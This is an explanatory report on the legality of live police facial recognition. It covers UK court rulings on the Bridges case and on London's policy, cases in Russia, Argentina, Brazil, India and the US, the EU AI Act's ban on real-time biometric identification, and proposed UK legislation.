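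Bridges lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and held that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give it more weight. Holgate and Farbey summarise this as a matter of "judgment not multiplication".

The reason for this approach is that a human rights claim is about the claimant's own rights. But the benefits weighed against those rights come from scanning the whole crowd, since police would find almost nobody by scanning only Bridges. Comparing the full benefit of a scan with its effect on one passer-by makes it very hard for a scan to fail the test.

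The ruling required police to write better rules for live facial recognition but did not ban it, and the rules could still be fairly permissive. Bridges's lawyers had proposed allowing scans only where police had reason to think a wanted person might be present, only at places such as airports and large events, and only to find serious criminals. Neither court considered these limits necessary.

### What the London policy allows

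Shaun Thompson, whom police had wrongly stopped near London Bridge, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch brought the next major case, against the Metropolitan Police. The force rewrote its policy after they sued, so by the time Holgate and Farbey heard the case in January 2026, it concerned the September 2024 policy. Hannah Slarks notes in the Panopticon article that the force had a big advantage over South Wales Police because it could read in the Bridges judgment what had troubled the Court of Appeal. Barristers from Slarks's chambers represented the force.

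The new policy permits overt scanning in three situations.

| Use | When police may scan | Whom they may list | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | The crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command area, or missing people are likely to be there | Suspects in the main types of crime there, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and some people under court orders; for a missing-person hotspot, all missing people the force is looking for | In the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres |
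| Protective security | To protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event when intelligence indicates a likely threat | Similar groups, plus people with terrorism convictions or cautions and people banned from the transport site | Within about 300 metres of the site or event, or near its closest transport links |
| Specific intelligence | Intelligence suggests that a person who qualifies for the list is likely to be at a particular place | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and some others | At that place |

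The force used the second category to scan people at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport for several hours that November.

Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with removing broad categories of people from the watchlist, including victims, people "at risk of harm" and associates of listed people. But police can still list a vulnerable person, or in some circumstances a victim of serious crime, when they have specific intelligence about where that person is likely to be.

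A senior officer must also decide whether each scan is proportionate. Under the policy, the officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same thing. The policy lists hospitals, places of worship, polling stations and schools as sensitive locations, but doesn't forbid scanning near them.

### Why the judges upheld it

The claimants accepted that the police had the legal power to use live facial recognition and to write a policy for it. They argued only that the policy left officers too much freedom, especially over where to scan, and so, in legal terms, lacked the "quality of law".

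Holgate and Farbey held that a broad power can still have that quality, depending on whether rules govern its use or the officers who apply it decide its scope at will. They took their definition of arbitrary decisions from an earlier stop and search case, in which Lord Bingham described officials acting on "whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or for an improper purpose. The European Court of Human Rights later found a breach in that case because officers could search people on no more than a hunch.

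The two judges concluded on 21 April 2026 that London's policy is very different. Police must show that a scan fits one of the three uses, build the list from defined categories, choose a permitted place and assess proportionality. All four conditions apply together, so an officer who scanned a street simply because they wanted to would break the policy.

Police may identify a crime hotspot from crime data, from intelligence or from "operational experience as to future criminality". The claimants particularly objected to the last of these as too vague and subjective, but the judges disagreed. They read the phrase as meaning the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which officers have to apply to the specific question of whether an area's crime rate, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter. They thought the public would expect police to use such knowledge.

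This is a reasonable reading, but it relies on trust. The judges also held that the claimants were not entitled to a breakdown of the operational judgments behind the force's choice of locations. Nobody has to write down the experience behind those judgments for the public, so outsiders can't check it as they could a crime statistic.

### How much of London could the police scan?

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for the claimants that hotspots and their surroundings covered 85 per cent of London, or 62 per cent when he counted only roads and paths. The police replied that hotspots covered 25 per cent of the city and that, after excluding places such as private buildings and rivers, only 7.6 per cent of it was both in a hotspot and suitable for cameras.

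The gap comes partly from what each side counted and partly from how a hotspot is defined. An area qualifies if either its crime rate or the increase in that rate is in the top quarter. If the two were unrelated, about 44 per cent of areas would meet at least one condition, close to the 47 per cent that Utley first calculated for hotspots alone. The police figure of exactly a quarter suggests that the force ranks areas by a single combined score, and so applies its policy more narrowly than the wording requires.

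The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw no inherent link between how much of a city a policy covers and whether it is lawful, since a rule could be clear even if it covered most of London, or arbitrary even if it covered one street. That correctly answers the question the claimants had asked, but asking that question can do little to protect people, because a policy of scanning every street every day would be foreseeable.

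The judges accepted some evidence about busy places. Lindsey Chiswick, for the force, agreed that crowds and crime often go together, but said the force doesn't choose places by how many people are there. About 97 faces a minute passed the camera at one hotspot, the Westfield shopping centre in west London, and about nine a minute at another, Thornton Heath. Tower Bridge and Tate Modern are crowded but would not qualify as hotspots.

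### Does the list have to fit the place?

The claimants' main argument was that police could put a man who lives and offends in south-west London on a list for a scan in the north-east. The judges thought the policy linked lists to places more closely than this suggested, because some suspects can be listed only if their alleged offence is of a type common at the hotspot. However, the offence types include theft, violence, drugs and fraud, so this rule probably excludes few people. The force also conceded that several groups need no connection with the place, including suspects in serious crime and everyone wanted by the courts. People wanted by the courts accounted for more than half of London's arrests in the year to September 2025.

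Holgate and Farbey reasoned that adding such people to a list causes "no more or less intrusion" on innocent passers-by, provided the list already included someone who could be found. The scan itself is equally intrusive however long the list is, since the software computes a template from every face. But longer lists produce more false alerts, and the judgment cites Mansfield's estimates of this effect. The judges' statement omits this extra risk, although it is small at London's current threshold.

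The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, gave the court figures showing how loosely watchlists were matched to the places where the cameras were used. Over 130 deployments in eight months, the average list had 15,537 entries, and the cameras correctly identified about nine people per deployment, or 0.06 per cent of the list.

The claimants also argued that the force reused its lists, because lists for different places were the same length. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence, but they reached no conclusion because the claimants had not made it part of their case and because it concerned how police applied the policy. The force's later records strengthen the claimants' argument, as they show lists for distant parts of London that differ by a single entry.

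### Scanning at protests

Carlo told the court she had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation because police had announced they would use face recognition. The claimants argued that the policy breached the rights to free expression and peaceful assembly under Articles 10 and 11 of the Convention. Both sides agreed that this argument raised the same legal question as the privacy claim, so it failed for the same reason.

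The policy doesn't prohibit scanning at protests, but it tells officers to consider whether a scan might discourage people from taking part. The judges thought this was an effective safeguard. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that officers can refuse or modify a deployment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had argued that police should need a stronger justification at protests than elsewhere. The judges said this concern might be important but was not the question before them.

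Less than four weeks later, the force scanned people on their way to the Unite the Kingdom march.

### What the case left open

The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether live facial recognition is a good idea, and they did not judge whether it works, is worth the cost or is an effective way to police. The claimants had told them expressly that they were not contesting proportionality. The ruling therefore establishes that London's rules are clear enough, but leaves open whether scanning millions of people under those rules is justified.

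Under the judgment, a policy that fails the test of foreseeability is unlawful without further argument, and proportionality becomes an issue when a policy passes. CMS's legal summary, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, reverses this and states that proportionality would have arisen only if the policy had failed.

William Page, a law lecturer at Birmingham, called the claimants' case surprisingly narrow in an article for the law blog Inforrm. Page regretted that nobody had asked the court to decide whether the scanning was necessary, and called the thin argument on race a missed opportunity. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the quality of law test, but said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk. Slarks expects many future cases to raise discrimination.

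The criticism is fair, although the claimants probably had a tactical reason. The Court of Appeal had already called the effect on a passer-by whose face produced no match negligible, and the High Court would have found it hard to disagree. Thompson would have had a stronger claim than Bridges because police had stopped him, but he had settled his claim about the stop itself.

A future claimant could also cite the force's own policy, under which a scan is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. The Court of Appeal rejected this approach of multiplying the effect on one person by the number of people scanned.

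The most pressing gap in the judgment concerns permanent cameras. The judges declined to consider the fixed cameras in Croydon or a possible link to ordinary CCTV, because they thought that would be speculation. When the force announced its fixed cameras for central London two months later, Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, wanted it to pause its use of the technology until Parliament had passed a law (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). The judgment gives little guidance on whether a camera that people pass every working day intrudes more than a van they meet once. The case also did not cover covert scanning.

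Thompson said he would seek to appeal. On 30 April, Big Brother Watch was asking supporters to fund the appeal (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). The judgment remains the leading authority on London's policy unless a higher court overturns it.

### Glukhin and the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing up to five years in prison. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said officers told him the cameras had recognised him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about 280 euros, for demonstrating alone with a "quickly assembled object" without giving notice.

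Russia neither admitted nor denied using face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted Glukhin's account, because nothing else explained how police had identified him so quickly and there was public evidence that they used such software in the metro. Russian law did not require police to record their searches or tell people about them, so he could hardly have produced better proof. This part of the ruling matters for secret scanning everywhere because it means a government can't defeat a claim simply by keeping no records and refusing to answer.

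On 4 July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had breached Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. It strongly doubted that Russian law met the "quality of law" test, because the law allowed police to use face recognition in connection with any kind of court proceedings, without independent control or limits on whom they could look for. But the court relied mainly on proportionality. Police had used very intrusive technology against Glukhin over a minor offence, a peaceful protest that neither harmed nor endangered anyone.

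The judgment binds only Russia, which had already left the Convention system and had no intention of complying. But the court's interpretation of Article 8 matters for the 46 remaining members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, whose courts must take such rulings into account. Under that interpretation, states that use face recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. Live scanning needs these most and also requires the highest level of justification.

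Moscow police were looking for Glukhin and found him, whereas the Cardiff cameras checked Bridges against a list and discarded the result. This difference may explain why the Strasbourg ruling seems hard to reconcile with the Court of Appeal's view that the effect on Bridges was negligible. The Strasbourg court did not rule on the thousands of passengers whose faces the metro's cameras compared with Glukhin's, so it left open how much justification a state needs for scanning them. It also did not say which crimes are serious enough for live scanning.

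Holgate and Farbey do not mention Glukhin in their judgment. The strongest passages in Glukhin concern justification, which Thompson and Carlo had chosen not to argue. A British court deciding whether scanning at a protest was proportionate could not easily leave Glukhin out.

Russian courts have given people who object to the cameras no comparable protection. Alena Popova, an activist police had detained during a solo protest in 2018, sued Moscow's authorities to stop them using face recognition. A district court dismissed the claim in November 2019.

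### Buenos Aires and the people who were not on the list

Buenos Aires began scanning faces live in April 2019, using city cameras, including those in the underground, to look for fugitives. The system was supposed to search only for people on a national register of outstanding arrest orders, which had roughly 40,000 entries.

The list itself caused one of the worst known errors. In July 2019 police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at Retiro station and held him for six days for a robbery he had nothing to do with. An official had entered his identity number in the register instead of the number of another man with the same name. The software had recognised Ibarrola correctly, so a police force that counted only mistaken face matches would record this as a success.

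A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, challenged the system in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. During the case, it emerged that the city's security ministry had made more than nine million requests for people's data from the national identity registry, which holds photographs of almost every Argentine. Some concerned leading politicians. In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system.

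City officials said that police also used the registry for other work, which may explain many of the nine million requests, so the total does not show that the cameras searched for nine million people. An examination of the system provided stronger evidence. It found that the system had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the national register, and that someone had manually deleted records, so nobody could fully reconstruct who had used the system or for what purpose.

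Judge Elena Liberatori ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. The city had not assessed its effect on people's rights beforehand, and the bodies meant to supervise it were not working. An appeal court largely upheld the decision in April 2023. It allowed the city to restart the system only after setting up proper supervision and assessing the risks, including discrimination.

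Like the British courts, the Argentine judges did not hold that looking for fugitives with live face recognition is always unlawful. But they examined how officials had used the system, whereas the judges in the London case set aside evidence about how police applied their policy because the claimants had challenged only the policy itself. Records exposed the abuse in Buenos Aires, even though the city's written rules set a clearer limit than London's do, allowing only people on one national register to be listed.

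### São Paulo's metro

Two separate court cases have concerned cameras that scan passengers' faces on the São Paulo metro. The first was about advertising screens that ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4, installed on platform doors in 2018. The screens had cameras that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotional reactions but did not check their faces against a watchlist. The consumer group Idec sued, and a judge ordered the company to switch off the cameras that September.

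ViaQuatro argued that the software only detected faces and did not identify anyone. The court still ruled in 2021 that the company had used passengers' images commercially without consent, and ordered it to pay 100,000 reais in collective damages. An appeal court raised this to 500,000 reais in 2023. The case is useful for judging commercial cameras, but police searching for wanted people rely on legal powers that advertisers don't have.

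The second case concerned the state-owned company that runs several other lines. It had ordered a new camera system with face recognition for stations that millions of people use. Public defenders and civil society groups went to court in 2020 to obtain the company's documents. In March 2022 they sued, arguing that the company had not properly assessed the risks to passengers. A judge quickly barred the company from using face recognition while the case continued. An appeal court later lifted the order, and the company began introducing the new system in November 2022.

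These interim decisions, made before a full hearing, did not settle whether a Brazilian transport operator may scan its passengers' faces to find wanted people.

### India and the United States

In the most prominent Indian case, S. Q. Masood, an activist, asked the Telangana High Court to declare the state's use of face recognition unlawful. Police in Hyderabad had stopped him in May 2021, told him to remove his face mask and photographed him without explaining why. In January 2022 the court called on the authorities to respond, but it does not appear to have ruled since.

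Masood has a strong starting point, because India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right and that any interference with it must have a basis in law and be proportionate. Police in Telangana have no specific law on face recognition to rely on. But until a court applies those principles to the scanning of faces in a crowd, it is uncertain how they would work in practice.

American courts have mostly dealt with retrospective searches. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after such a search, and his 2024 settlement bars officers from arresting anyone based on a face match alone. The agreement binds only Detroit's police and doesn't decide whether they may scan a crowd.

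One case did involve live scanning. Madison Square Garden Entertainment, a private company, used face recognition at its New York venues to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. Visitors sued under a city law that forbids businesses to sell biometric data or otherwise profit from trading it. A federal judge dismissed the claim in 2024, finding that the company had not profited in the way the law prohibits. The judge did not have to decide whether the scanning violated anyone's constitutional rights, which mainly protect people from the government.

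A challenge to police scanning would probably rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police can ordinarily look at anything people show in public, including their faces. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a mobile phone's movements, and in 2021 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to aircraft that filmed most of Baltimore. These rulings suggest that a camera network that tracks people around a city is more vulnerable in court than a single van that checks faces and deletes the scans.

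Secrecy also helps explain why there are so few American rulings. People can't sue over a scan they don't know about, and people in New Orleans didn't know about the live alerts until a newspaper revealed them.

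## Which laws allow or forbid it?

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from scanning crowds with live facial recognition, except to find particular people in serious cases, and only in countries that have passed a law allowing it. Britain has no statute written for face recognition. Its government announced one on 4 November 2026 but had not introduced the bill in Parliament two weeks later. The United States leaves the question mostly to states and cities, a few of which require a warrant for live scanning. China allows face scanning in public places if the cameras are needed for public security and marked with signs.

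### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains the ban on live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time remote biometric identification". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when software identifies people without their active involvement, in real time, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. A police scan of a station concourse meets all four conditions. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay, and a station with ticket barriers still counts as open to the public. The ban covers both overt and covert scanning, so putting up signs doesn't exempt the police.

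The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* contains three exceptions. Police may use face scanning to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects and convicted offenders, if the act lists the offence and national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

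The European Commission's *Annex II* lists 16 kinds of offence, including murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and "organised or armed robbery". It doesn't include theft, burglary, fraud, immigration offences or a robbery by one unarmed person. Wilding found that theft was the most common offence among British arrests, so many of the people British cameras find could not be targets in the EU. Someone who missed a court hearing could be a target only if the original charge was on the list.

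The act also limits police to using the software "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The Future of Privacy Forum interprets this as limiting each use to one person, except in the case of terrorist attacks. The act sets no maximum length for a watchlist, but London's list of more than 18,000 entries, which police reuse from one district to the next, would be very hard to defend under that wording.

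### Permission for each scan

Even when an exception applies, police need permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. *Recital 35*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "express and specific" authorisation, so a general licence to scan a city's stations would not be enough.

The judge needs objective evidence or clear indications that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. The judge must also consider the consequences for everyone affected and the scale of those consequences. The Court of Appeal took nearly the opposite approach in the Bridges case, where the number of people scanned added no weight to the claim.

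In an emergency, police can start scanning without permission if they ask for it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this applies only when getting permission beforehand is objectively impossible, so a busy court or a late decision to scan would not be enough.

Police must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards. They must notify the national data protection authority of every use. National authorities then send the Commission yearly reports that include the number of requests judges decided and the results. If this reporting works as intended, the public will be able to see how often judges refuse. Britain has no equivalent because police there authorise their own scans.

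An alert can't be the only basis for a decision with legal consequences, such as an arrest. Two trained people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than British practice, but two people comparing the same pictures may well make the same mistake, especially if the wrongly flagged person is the suspect's brother.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban doesn't cover passport gates, because a gate only checks that travellers are who they claim to be. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the act also excludes these one-to-one checks from its list of "high-risk" biometric systems, which must meet extra requirements. The list includes live identification wherever the law permits it.

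Border officers may also still identify people in person, including those who refuse to give their names or can't prove who they are. The act's preamble states that border control areas are not publicly accessible spaces, though an airport can contain both kinds of space. The ban would therefore cover cameras in a check-in hall if police used them to look for offenders, but not cameras at the passport desks.

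The EU AI Act does not cover national security. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation that found France led a group of governments that pressed for loopholes for police and border agencies.

The ban also doesn't cover organisations that scan faces for their own purposes, such as a shop looking for thieves. They still have to comply with data protection law, and the Milan airport case shows how difficult that is when the cameras also scan people who never agreed. If a company scans on behalf of the police, that counts as law enforcement and the ban applies.

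The largest gap is retrospective search. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the act treats it separately from live scanning. Article 26 requires police to get approval for these searches beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence of the offence. It also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

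Those limits were due to apply from August 2026. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, argues that retrospective police searches are effectively banned until a country has updated its laws to meet the act's conditions. But the EU has since postponed those conditions.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment left the bans in Article 5 in force but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in biometrics and policing until 2 December 2027. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may give police with older software even longer. The two bans the amendment added concern sexual images, not face scanning.

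European police therefore face strict limits on live scanning, while the act's main limits on searching recordings are not yet in force. The act doesn't define, in minutes or hours, how long the delay must be before a live scan counts as a retrospective search. A force that searches the morning's footage in the afternoon is probably doing a retrospective search, although this affects the people in the footage in much the same way as a live scan.

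### Which European countries allow live scanning?

The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law specifying which of them the police may use, for which offences, and who grants permission. EDRi points out that countries can also go further than the act and ban live scanning completely, including by private companies.

Police at Prague airport had used face recognition cameras since 2018, but the Czech Republic did not have the required law when the European ban took effect. They switched the system off in August 2025.

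The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live face searches, and its police began using them in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. The police need a judge's order and may look for missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, and people who pose a terrorist threat. Hesse can't extend the searches to robbery suspects on its own, because criminal investigations fall under federal law, which had no provision for live face searches in 2025.

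Other German plans concern developing police software. Kolain (2025) examines whether police could develop advanced systems in "regulatory sandboxes", supervised test programmes under the AI Act, without violating fundamental rights.

Sweden's government proposed a law in 2025 that would let police scan faces live within the exceptions to the EU ban. For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed software to detect abandoned bags and dangerous crowd movements but ruled out face recognition. Denmark and, to a large extent, Ireland are not bound by the ban, because both have special arrangements on EU police and justice law. An Irish bill drafted in 2023 would still have limited police to retrospective searches.

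In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events that break a law against showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant the Budapest Pride march. It also allowed police to use face recognition to identify participants, and extended such searches to petty offences generally. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros.

The Hungarian system compares pictures from the police with an official database, so the government could argue that the searches are retrospective. If police got results quickly enough to act during the march, the European ban in Article 5 would apply. None of its exceptions would cover the searches, because attending a forbidden march is not on the list of serious offences and doesn't carry a four-year sentence. If police searched the pictures days later, the ban would not apply, and the limits in Article 26 had not yet taken effect. Human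 rights law would still protect the marchers, as the Glukhin judgment shows.

More than 100,000 people joined the march on 28 June 2025, and police announced in July that they would not fine participants. The law may still have deterred some people from attending.

### What is law in Britain, and what is only a plan?

British police still rely on general legal powers and their own policies for face scanning. The government acknowledged in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* that Parliament has made rules for taking and keeping DNA and fingerprints. No comparable law governs when police may compute a template from the face of someone who is not suspected of anything.

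The Home Office consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, its questions included whether police should use the technology only above a certain level of harm, whether some uses should need independent approval, and when police should be able to search passport and immigration photos. These are the main choices European lawmakers have already made.

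In November, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out the government's high-level proposals. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government had received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion. The government also drew on a representative survey of 3,920 adults and concluded that the public supports a specific law but disagrees about what should be in it.

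The table compares current law with the plan as the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) presented it.

| Question | England and Wales now | Government plan |
|---|---|---|
| When may police scan? | When their own policy allows it and the scan is proportionate | Only when officers believe wanted people could be present; use must be proportionate and led by intelligence |
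| Who approves a scan? | A senior police officer, under force policy | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who may be on the watchlist? | Groups that the force's policy defines | Not specified in the announcement |
| Is bias testing compulsory? | Police must take reasonable steps to check for bias | Rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race |
| Who supervises? | Several regulators | A single independent body, which could ask a court to stop a force |
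| What applies to businesses? | Data protection law | Data protection law and a separate statutory code |

The condition that the people being sought "could be present" resembles a limit that Ed Bridges's lawyers proposed and the courts thought unnecessary. It would be only a small step towards tying scans to places. Seven London deployments near large stations produced one correct alert for every 2,800 faces, so officers with a citywide list could believe in good faith that someone on it would pass along almost any busy street. The condition would restrict police much more if the law also required a reason to expect each person on the list to be there.

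The meaning of "wanted" is also unclear. The Home Office praised police for using the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. Police arrested seven of them for breaking court orders or notification rules, and evidently were not looking to arrest most of the other 79. Unless the government plans to end such checks, it must intend the law to cover people whom police only want to check on.

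The new watchdog would replace and extend the work of existing supervisors. In extreme cases it could seek an injunction, a court order forbidding a police force to use the technology. It would normally do this after a force had broken the rules, whereas a European judge has to approve a scan before it begins. Liberty had asked for something closer to the European model, with a short statutory list of purposes and independent authorisation.

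The government intends to write a binding code of practice for police in consultation with the watchdog. The framework would also apply to other public bodies when they use biometric systems for law enforcement or some safeguarding work. The government's response refers to "overt surveillance technologies", so covert scanning would presumably remain under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

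The plan, which covers England and Wales, does not change police powers until Parliament passes the Police Reform Bill and ministers bring it into force. Police there already scan millions of faces a year, although Parliament has not yet voted on the rules. The Scottish government, by contrast, has said it will settle whether police use is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

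### What do the regulators think?

William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plan on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he called live facial recognition intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, but said the proposed law could provide the necessary safeguards while letting police use the technology.

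Webster lists many missing details, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, what will be in the act and what in the code, who will judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and how anyone will enforce the rules for businesses. It is also uncertain whether the new body will have enough money and expertise.

It matters which rules go in the act and which go in the code, because a later government can usually change a code much more easily. If the act required only proportionate use and left watchlists to the code, ministers could widen the lists without the scrutiny a new bill receives. Webster wants Parliament to be able to add new technologies to the framework, and expects face recognition to spread to existing camera networks, drones and cameras on officers' uniforms.

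Webster had also watched recent deployments and seen differences between forces. The data protection regulator, the ICO, has found problems too. In March 2026 its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* promised a report with lessons for all forces, which followed in August. The regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, on matters such as senior oversight, deleting data on time and testing for accuracy and bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

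The forces accepted all 107 audit recommendations at least in part, which is encouraging. But an average of about 21 per force suggests that the present rules, which forces largely write themselves, don't ensure consistent practice. An audit can't fix this alone, because its recommendations are only advice unless the regulator uses its formal powers.

Private operators have done no better. In 2021 the ICO investigated a group of organisations that used live facial recognition in public places. Local Government Lawyer's *Investigation of organisations using live facial recognition technology in public spaces* reported that none fully complied with data protection law. The planned code would give businesses clearer instructions, but without enforcement, they could ignore it as they ignored the earlier law.

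### American states and cities

No general federal law governs when American police may scan a crowd. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first big city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public.

City bans don't bind state or federal agencies. Boston's ordinance, for example, doesn't cover the state transit force that polices much of the city's public transport. City bans also can't stop the federal government from photographing travellers at airports.

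Some states have their own rules. Washington State's agencies may not identify people in real time or track them persistently without a warrant, an emergency, or a court order to find a missing person. Colorado adopted similar rules. Virginia forbids local police to use face recognition to follow an identified person through public places in real time. Maine bans most government use but allows police to request searches in serious cases. In many other states, the police department's own policy is the only specific limit.

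Illinois has the best-known law on face scanning by private companies. Since 2008, it has required them to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But it exempts contractors working for state or local government, so it may not protect passengers from a company that runs cameras for the police.

US senators from both parties have proposed the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which would guarantee air passengers the right to refuse a face scan at security and would limit what the government does with the pictures. A Senate committee postponed a vote on it in July 2025 after airlines and travel companies objected. The bill covers airport checkpoints and would not regulate police scanning in stations.

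### China's 2025 rules

In March 2025, China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security issued national rules on face recognition, which took effect on 1 June. Anyone who installs face recognition equipment in a public place must show that public security requires it, limit the area it covers and put up prominent signs. The rules forbid such cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms, public baths and toilets.

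They also forbid organisations to make face recognition the only way for people to prove who they are if another method can serve the same purpose. Organisations that hold face data on 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

These rules meaningfully limit a hotel or housing estate that demands a face scan at the door, but they limit the police much less. They don't restrict police use to a list of serious offences or require a judge to approve a live search. The ministry that helped write them also runs the police, and "public security" is broad enough to cover most of what police would want to do on a concourse.

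### One concourse and five robbery suspects

Suppose a gang has robbed passengers at knifepoint in a station on several Friday evenings. Police have custody photographs of five suspects, and the station operator offers the use of its cameras. The table shows what police would need to scan the concourse, assuming no emergency lets them start without permission.

| Place | May police scan? | Who must approve? |
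|---|---|---|
| EU country without a national law | No | Nobody can |
| EU country whose law covers this offence | Yes, for the suspects | A judge or independent authority |
| England and Wales now | Yes | A senior police officer |
| England and Wales under the plan | Probably | Not yet specified |
| Washington State | Yes, with a warrant | A judge |
| American state and city with no specific rule | Probably | Whoever the force's policy names |
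| China | Yes, with signs, if public security requires it | No judge |

In the EU, police can use live face scanning to find robbery suspects only if the robbery was organised or armed, so the gang and its knives both matter. Police could not search live for a man who acted alone and took phones by threatening people with his fists. To search for the gang, they could show the judge that the robberies took place on Fridays and ask to scan the concourse for a few hours on those evenings. They would also have to complete the rights assessment, register the system and notify the regulators.

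The short list would almost eliminate false alerts. At Mansfield's error rate, police with five pictures could expect one false alert for every 12 million passengers. If all five suspects walked through once and the system recognised 79 per cent of them, it would find about four. But wanted people who are not on the list could walk past without an alert.

British Transport Police could scan for the same gang with a superintendent's approval. Their policy requires them to assess the data protection risks, consider less intrusive methods and announce the scan. The policy would also let them add hundreds of other people to the watchlist, including some they only wanted to check on. Under the government's plan, police would need to believe that wanted people could be present, and the pattern of robberies would easily justify that belief.

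The British operator could not use police powers to run its own search. It would need its own justification under data protection law, and passengers could not realistically consent. The planned rules might also treat public and private operators differently. Network Rail, which runs many of the largest stations, is a public body and could come under the main framework, while a private operator would follow the code for businesses.

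An operator in the EU that scanned faces on its own behalf would avoid the ban on police scanning but would have trouble finding a legal basis. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a decision in which the Dutch data protection authority refused to accept other people's interest in fighting crime as grounds for processing biometric data. That case involved a company that had collected pictures from the internet, but the same reasoning would count against a station operator that justified its cameras mainly as a help to the police.

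In Washington State, police would need a warrant from a judge. The evidence against the five named men might be strong, but the cameras would also scan thousands of passengers who were not suspects, and it is unclear how closely a judge would examine the effect on them. In Portland, the city's police could not scan faces at all, and a private station operator could not do it for them. In China, the operator would put up signs, and the police could search for the five men and anyone else they considered a public security matter.

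## Do the security benefits justify scanning everyone?

Scanning a crowd is easiest to justify when police are looking for a few dangerous people who are likely to be in it. The case gets weaker as they add to the watchlist people wanted for minor offences, people they only want to check on and, under a Home Office policy from October 2026, people who have overstayed a visa. Live scanning does not appear to have stopped a terrorist attack in any documented case. The evidence that it keeps people away from protests is also limited, partly because hardly anyone has measured this effect.

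### The case for scanning

Britain's Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching" when the Home Office announced its planned law. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argues that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

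Suppose a man wanted for rape has moved house and cut off his family. No officer can memorise 18,000 faces and watch for all of them on a busy street, but a camera can. It will rarely flag the wrong person, since London's cameras raised only 17 false alerts in about 4.65 million scans this year. If the man might attack someone else, briefly scanning strangers and deleting their data at once seems justified to find him.

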